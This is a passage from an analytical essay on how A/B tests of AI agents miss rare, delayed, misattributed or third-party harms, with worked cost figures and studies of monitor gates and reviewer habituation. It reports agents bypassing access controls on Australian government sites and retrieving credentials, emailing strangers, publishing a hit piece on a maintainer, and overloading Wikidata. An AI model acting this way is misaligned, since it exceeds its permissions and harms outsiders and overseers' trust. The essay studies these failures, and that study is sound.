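Sigerson and colleagues list some exceptions. When Facebook tested sending people only the most relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. In another experiment, the company removed some quality filters, including those against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads, from the feed ranking of a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others on most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years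 they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

The workshop participants thought reversals were most common with changes to content quality, aggressive monetization in games, and some pricing experiments. A plausible explanation for the Facebook and YouTube cases is that people gradually learned whether the product was worth their time. The harm or benefit to each person was small, but it affected many people, so a long test could detect it in the average.

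### Whether the evidence covers severe failures

The evidence is somewhat reassuring about act-first. If the assistant saves people time in the first two weeks, it will probably still save them time after two months, and if it writes worse code, users will probably still be unhappy about it. But the Netflix tests compared short-run engagement with longer-run engagement, and neither measures the harm from a destroyed database.

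Suppose each user has 25 sessions in two months, 80% of users are still active at the end, and everyone who suffers a severe failure quits. Act-first's ten extra failures per million sessions would then lower retention by only 0.02 percentage points. In a test with a million users per arm, that is about a third of a standard error, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 63 million users per arm. If the time saved raised retention by even 0.1 points, retention would be higher at both two weeks and two months. The two-week result would correctly predict the two-month result, even though the average user gained $2.50 in time and lost $5.00 to severe failures.

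Workshop participants warned that the short-run version of a metric may predict its long-run version poorly when the outcome is an infrequent, one-time event, or when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. Act-first arguably involves both situations.

They also generally agreed that surrogates work well only among experiments of the same class, so one learned from notification tests could badly mislead a team working on ranking. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) argues more formally that conditions ruling out a surrogate paradox in one study protect the next study only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which the paper describes as unlikely. A company whose past assistants all asked before deleting data has no experiments that show how time saved relates to losses once an assistant stops asking.

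Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, try to relax these assumptions using data from 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. They found evidence that both surrogacy and comparability fail, partly because users keep encountering a new feature after the test window closes, and it continues to affect them in ways the early measures cannot reflect. Their method finds past experiments whose effects followed a similar path in the first 20 days and uses them to predict the effect on day 55. This is sensible for a company that has made many similar launches, but the closest matches for act-first would probably be other time-saving features, such as a faster search box, that could not delete anything.

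Long experiments are also a selective sample. Teams usually stop tests with very large effects early, whether good or bad, so tests that run for months tend to have modest effects, and especially few of them involve obviously harmful changes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is still little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time, even though the participants broadly agreed that reversals are rare.

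The availability of surrogates may also influence what companies build. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) cites research on cancer drugs suggesting that scientists favor treatments they can evaluate with short-run outcomes. A product team that did the same would favor an assistant that saves minutes this week over one that prevents a loss next year.

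### Novelty effects

A novelty effect occurs when users' response to a change fades as they get used to it. In a primacy effect, the response grows instead. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) warns that either can lead to a wrong decision if the lasting effect differs from the one in the test. Notifications, described in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), are a typical example of a novelty effect because people respond eagerly at first, then learn to ignore them or turn them off.

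The workshop participants considered novelty effects common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. After Pinterest added badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% but remained positive. One platform discards the first few days of data. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* instead compares people who are seeing the change for the first time with people who have seen it many times.

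Delayed harm differs from a novelty effect, in which users change their behavior over time, because the damage has already happened and takes time to surface. The contracts that the assistant deleted on day three are gone whether or not the user is still excited about it in week two, and the daily figures for time saved will show no trend that would reveal the loss. Discarding the first few days of data might even remove the session in which the deletion happened. A longer test can help with both problems, but it helps with delayed harm only if the loss eventually reaches the company's records, and many losses never do.

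Early enthusiasm could still make act-first look better than it is. If the time saved were worth $0.14 a session at first but later fell to $0.10, and severe failures added $0.12 a session in costs, a two-week test that measured everything perfectly would show a gain of $0.02 a session instead of the long-run loss of $0.02. These novelty effects are well documented for notifications and badges. The evidence for agents is weaker, and the gains may instead grow as users learn which tasks to hand over.

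### Early vigilance

People may also watch a new assistant closely at first and stop it before it does damage. Suppose act-first users prevent half of its severe failures this way during the test. The rate falls from 20 to 10 per million sessions, the same as under ask-first, so the test would show no difference however many sessions it included. The rate goes back to 20 once users stop watching.

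Some evidence suggests that vigilance fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

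Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they had no direct measure of code quality. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable. The reviewers were also judging finished code, whereas a user of act-first has to notice a dangerous command before it runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites separate research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen repeatedly. It also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it.

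Fading vigilance also weakens the case for ask-first. If users eventually approve half of the dangerous steps they would once have refused, ask-first's failure rate rises from 10 to 15 per million sessions. Act-first then adds only five failures per million sessions. These cost an average of $0.10 a session, which equals the value of the time act-first saves. A short test could therefore overstate how much approval prompts protect users, as well as understate the danger of removing them.

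### Trust that grows later

There is better evidence that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, described earlier, users with about 750 sessions used full automatic approval roughly twice as often as new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on the same study, attributes the steady rise in agents' autonomy to causes including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

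*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey of 171 agent users and 65 non-users, found that people with more experience of agents were more willing to take risks for a bigger payoff and more inclined to trust the agent over themselves. Respondents answered only once, so those who trusted agents from the start may have used them more. Heavier users were no less concerned about relying too much on AI tools.

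Growing trust can change whether act-first is better than ask-first if it leads users to hand over riskier work, because each failure then costs more. If they only run more sessions of the same kind, benefits and losses grow together and the net effect per session stays the same. Suppose new users keep act-first away from important data, so that a severe failure costs $5,000. Act-first is then worth $0.05 more per session than ask-first, and a perfect two-week test would correctly show this. A year later, the same users have given it access to their live databases, a severe failure costs $20,000, and act-first is worth $0.10 less per session than ask-first.

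None of these studies measured whether severe failures became more frequent or more damaging as trust grew. A company could start to find out by tracking how often an act-first agent can reach live data or backups, and comparing new users with experienced ones. Such access is common enough to measure in an ordinary-sized test, and the company can record it before a failure occurs.

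## Consequences that go unrecorded, arrive late or are blamed on something else

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that when the assistant destroys something, the company hears about it during the test and knows that the assistant did it. In practice, the company may never record the loss, may learn of it after the test closes, or may record it under another cause. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of severe-failure costs under ask-first and act-first that the company records in time and attributes to the assistant. Then

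measured effect of act-first = $0.10 − ($0.40 × r₁ − $0.20 × r₀)

| What the company records | Ask-first failures per million sessions | Act-first failures per million sessions | Measured effect per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure | 10 | 20 | −$0.10 |
| 30% of failures in both arms | 3 | 6 | +$0.04 |
| Failures that surface during a two-week test, when the average delay is 60 days | 1.1 | 2.2 | +$0.08 |
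| 80% of failures under ask-first, 40% under act-first | 8 | 8 | +$0.10 |
| None, because it blames backups for all of them | 0 | 0 | +$0.10 |

These are averages over many tests, so a larger sample would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. The 80% and 40% figures are invented, but such a gap is plausible because someone answering approval requests is watching the session and will probably notice a missing folder sooner than someone who is away from the computer.

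### Users who leave after a loss

Suppose the company learns about losses from a survey at the end of the test and analyzes only the users who answer. In each arm, 2% of users (4,000 of 200,000) close their accounts before the survey. Most do so for ordinary reasons, but those who leave include everyone whose data the assistant destroyed. The survey then contains no severe failures, so act-first appears to gain the full $0.10 a session.

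The time saved in the act-first arm is worth 200,000 × $0.10, or $20,000, which is the cost of one severe failure. One extra loss among the 4,000 missing users therefore cancels the benefit, and the expected number of extra losses is two. Comparing how many users left each arm would not reveal these losses, because chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by about 90.

Assuming the worst about the missing users does not help much either. If all 4,000 had each lost $20,000, act-first would cost $400 a session, which is implausible. It is better to search for destructive commands in the session logs of everyone who left, then call the few people whose logs contain one.

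### Losses that surface after the test closes

Suppose sessions are spread evenly over a test of T days, and the delay between damage and its discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of D days. Then

share discovered before the test closes = 1 − (D/T)(1 − e^(−T/D))

In a two-week test, the share is 11% when the average delay is 60 days, and act-first looks beneficial whenever the average delay is longer than about nine days.

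With a 60-day delay, the company would have to run the test for about 96 days to get the sign right, and act-first would destroy data throughout. It could instead end the test after two weeks and keep recording losses that trace back to sessions from the test. After about 35 more days it would have recorded half of those losses, and the measured effect would turn negative soon afterward. This delays the launch but exposes nobody else to the risk. The company has to keep its logs long enough to match a late complaint to a session.

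### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI research model gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website, and OpenAI took almost two months to find out. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in internal training and evaluation. The model was experimental, not intended for release, and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. Although the incident did not occur in an A/B test of a product, it shows how long an operator's measurements can miss a consequence.

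Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked the model to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. It found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, and looked through technical information and source code, still searching for the spending data.

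The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 55 |
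| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 89 |

A two-week test that started on the day of the access would have ended almost six weeks before OpenAI documented the incident. OpenAI had records of what the model did but reviewed them only after a separate incident in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review covered billions of runs.

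The next 29 days were a delay in disclosure, not measurement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also objected to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. His government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the incident involved a crime.

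Accounts of the damage changed over those weeks. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said that the model had created a small test file on the server and that there was no evidence it had accessed credentials. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that on 24 September Albanese said the model had written files, while OpenAI's public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had written files and added that it had retrieved credentials. Both OpenAI and the government have said they found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. An analyst rating the incident's severity could have reached a different answer on each of those dates.

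### The lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had been deleted. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent deleted the show. Tom's Hardware and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeated this account. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that TV4 at first confirmed only a technical failure and did not know of the claim about AI.

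Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error caused the loss, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027. TV4's version is better supported because it comes from an investigation and a named executive, though the broadcaster has an interest in how people explain the loss. Someone keeping a list of agent failures might have added this incident on 14 October and removed it two days later, when Prada (2026) reported TV4's explanation in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*.

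In either version, the season was lost only because the backup failed and a person or agent had permission to delete the edit. If Aftonbladet's sources were right, the agent, its access rights and the backup were all causes, and fixing any one of them would have saved the season.

Shared causes like these make it hard to divide the blame for act-first's failures. In the earlier example, act-first completes 1,000 unauthorized deletions per million sessions and ask-first completes 500, and 2% of them destroy something irreplaceable. Suppose the 2% is the chance that no working backup exists:

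severe failures = completed deletions × chance that no backup works

Approval requests would prevent ten of act-first's 20 severe failures per million sessions. Reliable backups would prevent all 20, and so would access rights that kept the assistant away from important data. These shares (50%, 100% and 100%) add up to 250%, so an incident form that allows only one cause will give a misleading count. If staff write "backup failure" every time, the records will show no severe failures caused by the assistant in either arm. If the chance that no backup works falls to 1%, act-first adds five failures per million sessions instead of ten, and its benefits equal the added harm.

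Misattribution can also make act-first look worse than it is. In the previous section's example, ask-first users grow careless and approve harmful steps, which raises ask-first's failure rate from 10 to 15 per million and makes act-first break even. If the company records those failures as user error, ask-first's rate still appears to be 10, and act-first appears to lose $0.10 a session.

Random assignment lets the company avoid the argument over blame by counting every loss of irreplaceable data in each arm, whatever the cause. If users destroy such data themselves 50 times per million sessions in both arms, the totals are 60 and 70, and the difference is still ten. But the losses users cause add noise, so detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 10.2 million sessions per arm, compared with 2.35 million if the company could reliably identify the assistant's failures.

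### Replaying a log under a new rule

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, examine when a company with good logs can work out what a different rule would have done without testing it on users. In their setup, a second model called a monitor gives each of the agent's proposed actions a risk score. A gate then uses the score to allow the action, end the run, or refuse the action and let the agent try something else. The existing logs come from a gate that allowed every action.

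The method takes each logged run, or episode, and recomputes what the new gate would have done with the recorded scores, up to the first step at which the old and new gates differ. The probability of harm under the new gate is then the sum of three parts:

P(harm) = P(harm, gates never differ) + P(harm, new gate ends the episode) + P(harm, agent continues after a refusal)

If the old and new gates make the same decisions throughout an episode, the logged outcome still applies. If the new gate ends the episode, any harm before that point still counts, and the company has to state what it assumes about the period afterward. Zhao and colleagues assume no further harm. If the agent continues after a refusal, the log doesn't show what would have happened next, because the old gate never refused anything.

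Whether a gate would have prevented a harm depends on when the harm happened. Suppose an episode has four steps, numbered from 0, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that ends the episode at any score above 0.94 would end it at step 2, which would prevent harm at step 3 but be too late to prevent harm at step 1. If the log records that the agent caused harm but not when, the company can't tell which of these happened. It couldn't learn which is more common by collecting a million more episodes with the same gap.

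Zhao and colleagues measured how much it matters to record when harm occurs, using agents that ran commands in a sandbox, a closed environment. They counted breaking a set policy as harm. Using 1,000 episodes with the timing of harm recorded, they could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep the harm rate at or below 5.1%. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 11.1%. Harm might have occurred under the gate in 94 episodes, but the timing showed that the gate would have acted first in 55 of them. On a separate set of 300 episodes, leaving out the timing raised the certified limit from 6.4% to 15.9%.

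An act-first log could easily have the same gap. If a customer reports a week later that a database is gone, the company needs to know whether the assistant destroyed it before or after the step where ask-first would have requested approval. An analyst can sometimes reconstruct the timing. In a simulated airline booking system, Zhao and colleagues did so for all 1,200 episodes by rerunning an automatic checker on the logged actions, because those actions fully determined the state of the database.

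### Rerunning only the blocked episodes

For gates that refuse an action and let the agent retry, Zhao and colleagues collected the data missing from the log through selective reruns. They logged 7,200 episodes and saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring step. For each gate, they then restored the state from just before the first action the gate would have blocked, refused that action, and let the agent continue. They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show that its harm rate was at most 25% and its task success rate at least 37%.

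| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate would block an action | 1,032 (14%) | 2,929 (41%) |
| Possible harm rates, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimated harm rate after reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns | Reject | Approve |

The estimate for gate 2 is 1,140 harmful episodes out of 7,200, or 15.8%. In 387 of them the gate would not have intervened, in 23 the harm came before a block at the last step, and in 730 the harm occurred after a rerun. Live runs led to the same decisions on both gates. A shortcut that treated each refusal as the end of the episode put gate 1's harm rate at 24.5%, and taking that figure at face value would have meant approving the gate.

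The reruns took 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live, and about half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have reached the right decisions. Both figures assume that the log already exists. Including the calls needed to create it, the total was 66% of the calls in the full live test.

A company could adapt this to act-first. Its ask-first logs already record what happens when users approve a step, as they usually do. The company would mainly need to rerun the sessions in which users refused, letting the refused step run on a restored copy of the data to see what act-first might have destroyed.

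The method is not precise enough to measure severe failures directly, however. In all four of the retry-gate comparisons, live harm was higher than predicted, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. That is fine for judging a limit of 25%, but 0.1 points is 1,000 per million, and act-first adds ten per million. Zhao and colleagues also prove that more reruns cannot help if

share of episodes needing reruns × restoration error ≥ gap between the true harm rate and the limit

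If 1% of sessions needed reruns and the gap were ten per million, the restoration error would have to be below 0.1 percentage points. The company could more realistically use reruns to count a common precursor, such as unauthorized deletions of live data.

Replay also assumes that the agent does not know about the new rule. When Zhao and colleagues announced a stopping gate in the agent's instructions, the share of episodes that ended in an abort was 7 percentage points higher than with the same gate unannounced. Telling an assistant that it no longer needs permission could also change its behavior, and users might give it different work.

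### Outcomes the operator cannot log

Most of these problems arguably call for better logs, which can reverse a decision. If better logs raise the share of failures the company records from 30% to 60% in both arms, act-first's measured effect falls from +$0.04 to −$0.02 a session. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare incident only because it had kept records of what its model did.

But someone has to search the records. The Next Web observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had found such incidents through manual audits and outside researchers, and never through automated detection. Anthropic's audit covered 141,006 evaluation runs. And many consequences happen in systems that the operator does not run:

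| Outcome | Who can record it |
|---|---|
| The command the assistant sent, when, and with what permission | The operator |
| Whether another system carried out the command | The operator, if that system's reply is accurate |
| Whether a working backup exists | The customer or its cloud provider |
| Whether anyone needed the data | The customer, perhaps months later |

In the PocketOS case, Cursor could have logged the request to delete the storage volume, but only Railway could find out whether the data was recoverable. The car-rental businesses discovered which bookings were missing when customers arrived to collect their cars. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could describe the commands its model ran, but Services Australia had to check its own server to confirm the vulnerability.

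In the act-first test, the two arms together would complete about 300 unauthorized deletions, few enough for the company to contact every affected user after three months and ask whether anything important was gone. It would still have only about six severe failures to compare, but it would be less likely to miss them. It would have no list of affected people who never used the assistant, such as a driver whose booking had disappeared.

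## Harm to people outside the experiment

An A/B test records outcomes only for the users it randomizes, so it leaves out losses to anyone else.

The usual analysis also assumes that each user's outcome depends only on that user's own assignment. If zᵢ is the version that user i gets and Yᵢ is the outcome, then

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

Interference means that one person's assignment affects someone else's outcome. If the harm falls on people who don't use the product, the estimate can be correct for users but omit the harm to everyone else. Harm that falls equally on the treatment and control groups cancels when the company subtracts one group's average from the other's, so the estimate is wrong even for users.

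### Messages to people who are not customers

Suppose act-first sends strangers an average of one email per session, while ask-first users approve only 0.2. An unwanted email takes 30 seconds to read and delete, which costs the recipient $0.25 at $30 an hour. The extra emails cost strangers 0.8 × $0.25 = $0.20 a session, twice the value of the time act-first saves. Over 200,000 sessions, users gain $20,000 and strangers lose $40,000. Although this harm is common, a larger sample would not reveal it, because the test measures only the effects on users.

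Some messages may also do severe harm. If one message in 100,000 costs its recipient $20,000, for instance by falsely accusing them of fraud, act-first adds another $0.16 in expected damage per session. The act-first arm of the test would send about two such messages, and the company would hear of them only if someone complained.

AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents email accounts and open-ended goals. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct what one agent did. The agent found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the record of a code change, sent him a thank-you note and logged the task as complete. Pike was furious, but a test that measured task completion would have counted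 the note as a success. A month earlier, AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* had described about 300 emails that agents tried to send to NGOs and game journalists in two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, and most of the emails contained factual errors.

### A shared queue

Suppose the assistants send requests to a help desk that can handle 100 an hour. Ask-first users send 80 an hour in total. The act-first version sends a second copy of one request in five, in case the first gets lost. In the simplest queue model, the average wait in minutes is 60 ÷ (100 − requests per hour).

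| Share of users on act-first | Requests per hour | Average wait, ask-first users | Average wait, act-first users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 3 minutes | – |
| Half | 88 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| All | 96 | – | 15 minutes |

Both groups wait two minutes longer than before the test began, so the test shows no difference in waiting time. After a full launch, everyone waits 12 minutes longer. If each session involves one wait and a minute of waiting costs one cent, the delay costs $0.12 a session, which outweighs the $0.10 of time saved. A cautious pilot with 5% of users on act-first would reveal even less, because the average wait would still be only 3.1 minutes.

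Something similar may have happened in May 2026 to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets the public search the database of facts behind Wikipedia. Half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation says that traffic from agents it believes OpenAI operated may have contributed. In a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator that appears to concern the same outage, engineers wrote that timeouts returned to normal once they blocked a scraper. A company comparing two agents that both relied on the service would have seen the same timeouts in both arms, and its experiment would not have included the researchers and librarians who couldn't get an answer.

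Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose 200 users, half in each arm, each want one of 100 appointments. The act-first arm books immediately, so 70 of its users get one, compared with 30 in the ask-first arm. The test shows a 40-point gain, but after launch there are still only 100 appointments for 200 people. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work at LinkedIn in which this kind of competition, over a shared budget, produced a bias of up to 230% of the effect.

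Harm can spread in a third way, through the model itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a recommender trained on everyone's behavior can pass the effects of a change on to control users. A company that trains an agent on live responses from both arms, as Cursor's method could allow, would have the same problem. In the recommender experiment, only 10% of users got the change, which limited the effect on the rest.

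### The matplotlib dispute and other intrusions

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, closed a proposal for a minor performance improvement from an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). According to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors, and the volunteers have to review a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code. This backlog also affects people who write their own code, because their submissions wait in the same queue.

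The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator's usual reply when the agent reported a comment on its code: "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Such doubts are reasonable, since Gizmodo reports that the owner of another agent, which posted a public complaint after Wikipedia banned it, said he "might have suggested" the post.

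A user-randomized test would have treated the operator as the user. It would have recorded one rejected code change, one mild criticism (the operator told the agent to be more professional) and a user who kept the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh would not have appeared in the data. The test would also miss benefits to outsiders. If the maintainers had accepted a sound improvement, everyone who uses matplotlib would have gained. An approval step might have stopped the post, but an operator who didn't want questions might have approved it unread or switched the step off.

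Automated evaluators can also miss intrusions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that, in a setting similar to the Medicare incident, bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag the bypass. A test that used such a grader would have counted some of these sessions as successes.

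Harm to outsiders sometimes shows up in user metrics. OpenAI describes a conversation in which an assistant repeatedly helped a user try to make a girl cry. The user's growing unhappiness with the results helped identify the problem. Such a signal depends on the user caring about the outcome or suffering from it, and someone sending mass promotional email may do neither.

### Randomizing groups, regions or time periods

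If colleagues share a queue, the company can assign whole workplaces instead of individual users, which is called cluster randomization. This captures the delay that act-first users impose on one another, as long as workplaces don't share queues.

Randomizing by workplace reduces statistical power, because people in the same workplace tend to have similar outcomes. With 1,000 users per workplace and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The 200,000 sessions in each arm then provide only as much information as about 18,000 independent sessions, and the standard error for time saved rises from $0.016 to $0.052. The $0.10 gain is no longer statistically significant.

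Assigning whole cities to one version of the assistant or the other can also bring non-users into the comparison. A company could launch a version that acts without asking first in 20 cities, keep the version that asks first in 20 others, and compare waiting times at clinics for all residents, including those who have never used the assistant. This works only for harm that stays within a city, and harm from emails to strangers usually spreads further.

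A switchback test assigns everyone to act-first in some time periods and ask-first in others. Alternating by day would reveal the full 12-minute delay in the queue example, provided the backlog cleared overnight. But a two-week test would then have only 14 observations, however many users it included. If average waits normally vary by 2 minutes from day to day, the smallest increase it could reliably detect is a little over 3 minutes.

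Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. *When Both Sides Adapt* treats this as a spillover across time, because earlier prompts and responses affect later ones. Users who stop checking the assistant's work on act-first days may not start again on ask-first days. If the assistant deletes a folder on Monday, someone may first notice the loss on Tuesday, when the other version is running.

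### Randomizing both sides of a market

In a two-sided test, a platform divides both buyers and sellers, or both viewers and creators, into arms, and the people in each arm deal only with each other. Act-first agents would contact only sellers in their own arm, so the company could see how those sellers fared.

Shen and colleagues at Snap measured the effect of this separation on a large short-video platform. They ran an A/A test and varied the share of creators whose videos each viewer could see. Cutting that share from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for new and little-known content by 12.3% and the number of videos watched to the end by 19.0%. With 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

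The explanation is that a viewer with fewer videos to choose from gets a worse best match. If the quality of matches follows a power law with exponent α, restricting viewers to a share p of creators causes a proportional loss of about

1 − p^(1/α)

The loss doesn't shrink as the platform grows. To keep it below ε, each arm needs a share of at least (1 − ε)^α. For viewing time, Shen and colleagues estimate α at 14.9, so keeping the loss below 5% requires 47% of both viewers and creators in each arm, which leaves almost no room for another test. For completed videos, α is 9.2 and the required share is 62%, which two arms can't both have. The formula also predicted a loss of 21.3% in the 2% arm, which was lower than the actual loss.

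Smaller arms also have less power, because the smallest detectable effect is roughly proportional to 1/√p, where p is the share of users in each arm. It is five times as large at 2% as at 50%. The loss from separation appears in both arms, so it mostly cancels in a real test. But the company still measures the change in a thinner market than the one it will launch into, and an agent that can contact fewer sellers may bother fewer of them.

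### Guardrails when effects spill over

A guardrail that protects people outside the experiment needs to allow for spillovers as well as chance. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) simulates a ride-hailing company that pays drivers to work in selected zones of New York City. The payments attract drivers from neighboring zones, so total trips can rise while service gets worse where passengers already wait longest. The guardrail limits the loss of trips in the 46 zones with the longest waits.

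The company has data from periods in which it assigned payments to zones at random, but few of those periods match the exact plan it wants to launch. It therefore has to extrapolate from similar ones. The method approves a plan only if

estimated effect on protected zones − largest plausible extrapolation error − margin for chance ≥ −tolerance

In the scenario where only the protected zones lost trips to their neighbors, 16% of the plans chosen using the estimates alone breached the guardrail, compared with 0.06% of those chosen using the cautious rule. With six months of data, however, the cautious rule produced 43% fewer extra trips on average, partly because it often led to no change. This happened in 76% of simulations with one month of data, about a quarter with six months and 4% with two years.

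The protection depends on knowing who affects whom. Kim and colleagues made the spillovers follow passengers' trips between zones, while the method still assumed that only adjacent zones affected each other. More than half of the method's choices then breached the guardrail. A company testing a coding agent would have had no reason to count Shambaugh among the people the agent could affect.

### Asking the recipients

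For unwanted email, the company's logs already record the number of messages, so it mainly needs to estimate their cost to recipients. It could ask 1,000 recipients from each arm how much time a message took and whether they wanted it. If the cost has a standard deviation of about $0.50 across recipients, this survey would estimate each arm's average to within about three cents. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told Willison that recipients had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted, so operators who guess the cost instead of asking recipients may get it wrong.

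Angry recipients may be more likely to answer a survey, and the survey is itself one more unsolicited email. A survey is also too small to find rare, severe harm. If one message in 100,000 does serious damage, a survey of 2,000 recipients has a 98% chance of including none of the victims. Putting a link for reporting problems in every message would reach all the recipients, but not someone who is the subject of a false blog post.

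### Costs the company has no reason to count

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. A company has a commercial reason to measure the delay in the help-desk queue, because its customers may leave if they all wait 15 minutes. It could also estimate the harm from emailing strangers, but they don't pay for the product, and a better experiment won't give the company a commercial reason to care about them.

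Liability and reputation can supply some of the missing incentive. Suppose the company values its users' time in full and expects to bear a share h of the $0.20 that act-first's routine emails cost strangers. Its calculation becomes

$0.10 − $0.20h

and it rejects act-first if h is above one half. For routine emails h is probably close to zero, since few people will sue over 25 cents. Someone who has lost $20,000 has much more reason to sue, so liability may work better for severe failures than for common nuisances.

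The victim still has to find someone to hold responsible. An Air Canada customer won compensation for false information from the airline's chatbot, and RNZ (2026) asks what would have happened without a paper trail leading back to the company. Shambaugh faced an anonymous operator who switched between several companies' models. By contrast, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026).

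Public exposure has also changed what operators do. AI Village told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email after the complaints. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned agent activity by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. But most of the 19 incidents OpenAI has published took place in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. A two-week test will rarely last long enough to include a lawsuit or a damaging news story, so a company that expects to pay for harm to outsiders has to add an estimate of that cost to the test result before deciding whether to launch.

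## Treating "no significant harm" as evidence of safety

Suppose the act-first company learns of every severe failure in its test. If there are two failures under ask-first and four under act-first, the estimated increase is ten per million sessions, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from −14 to +34. The interval includes zero, so the increase is not statistically significant, and many companies would ship the feature.

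A manager could ask three different questions about this result:

1. Is there evidence of harm? The test provides very little, because chance could easily produce two failures against four.
2. Is there evidence that the harm is below a tolerable margin? No. Act-first breaks even at five extra failures per million sessions, and the interval extends to 34.
3. What loss should the company expect? The best estimate is ten extra failures per million at $20,000 each, or $0.20 a session, which is twice the value of the time saved.

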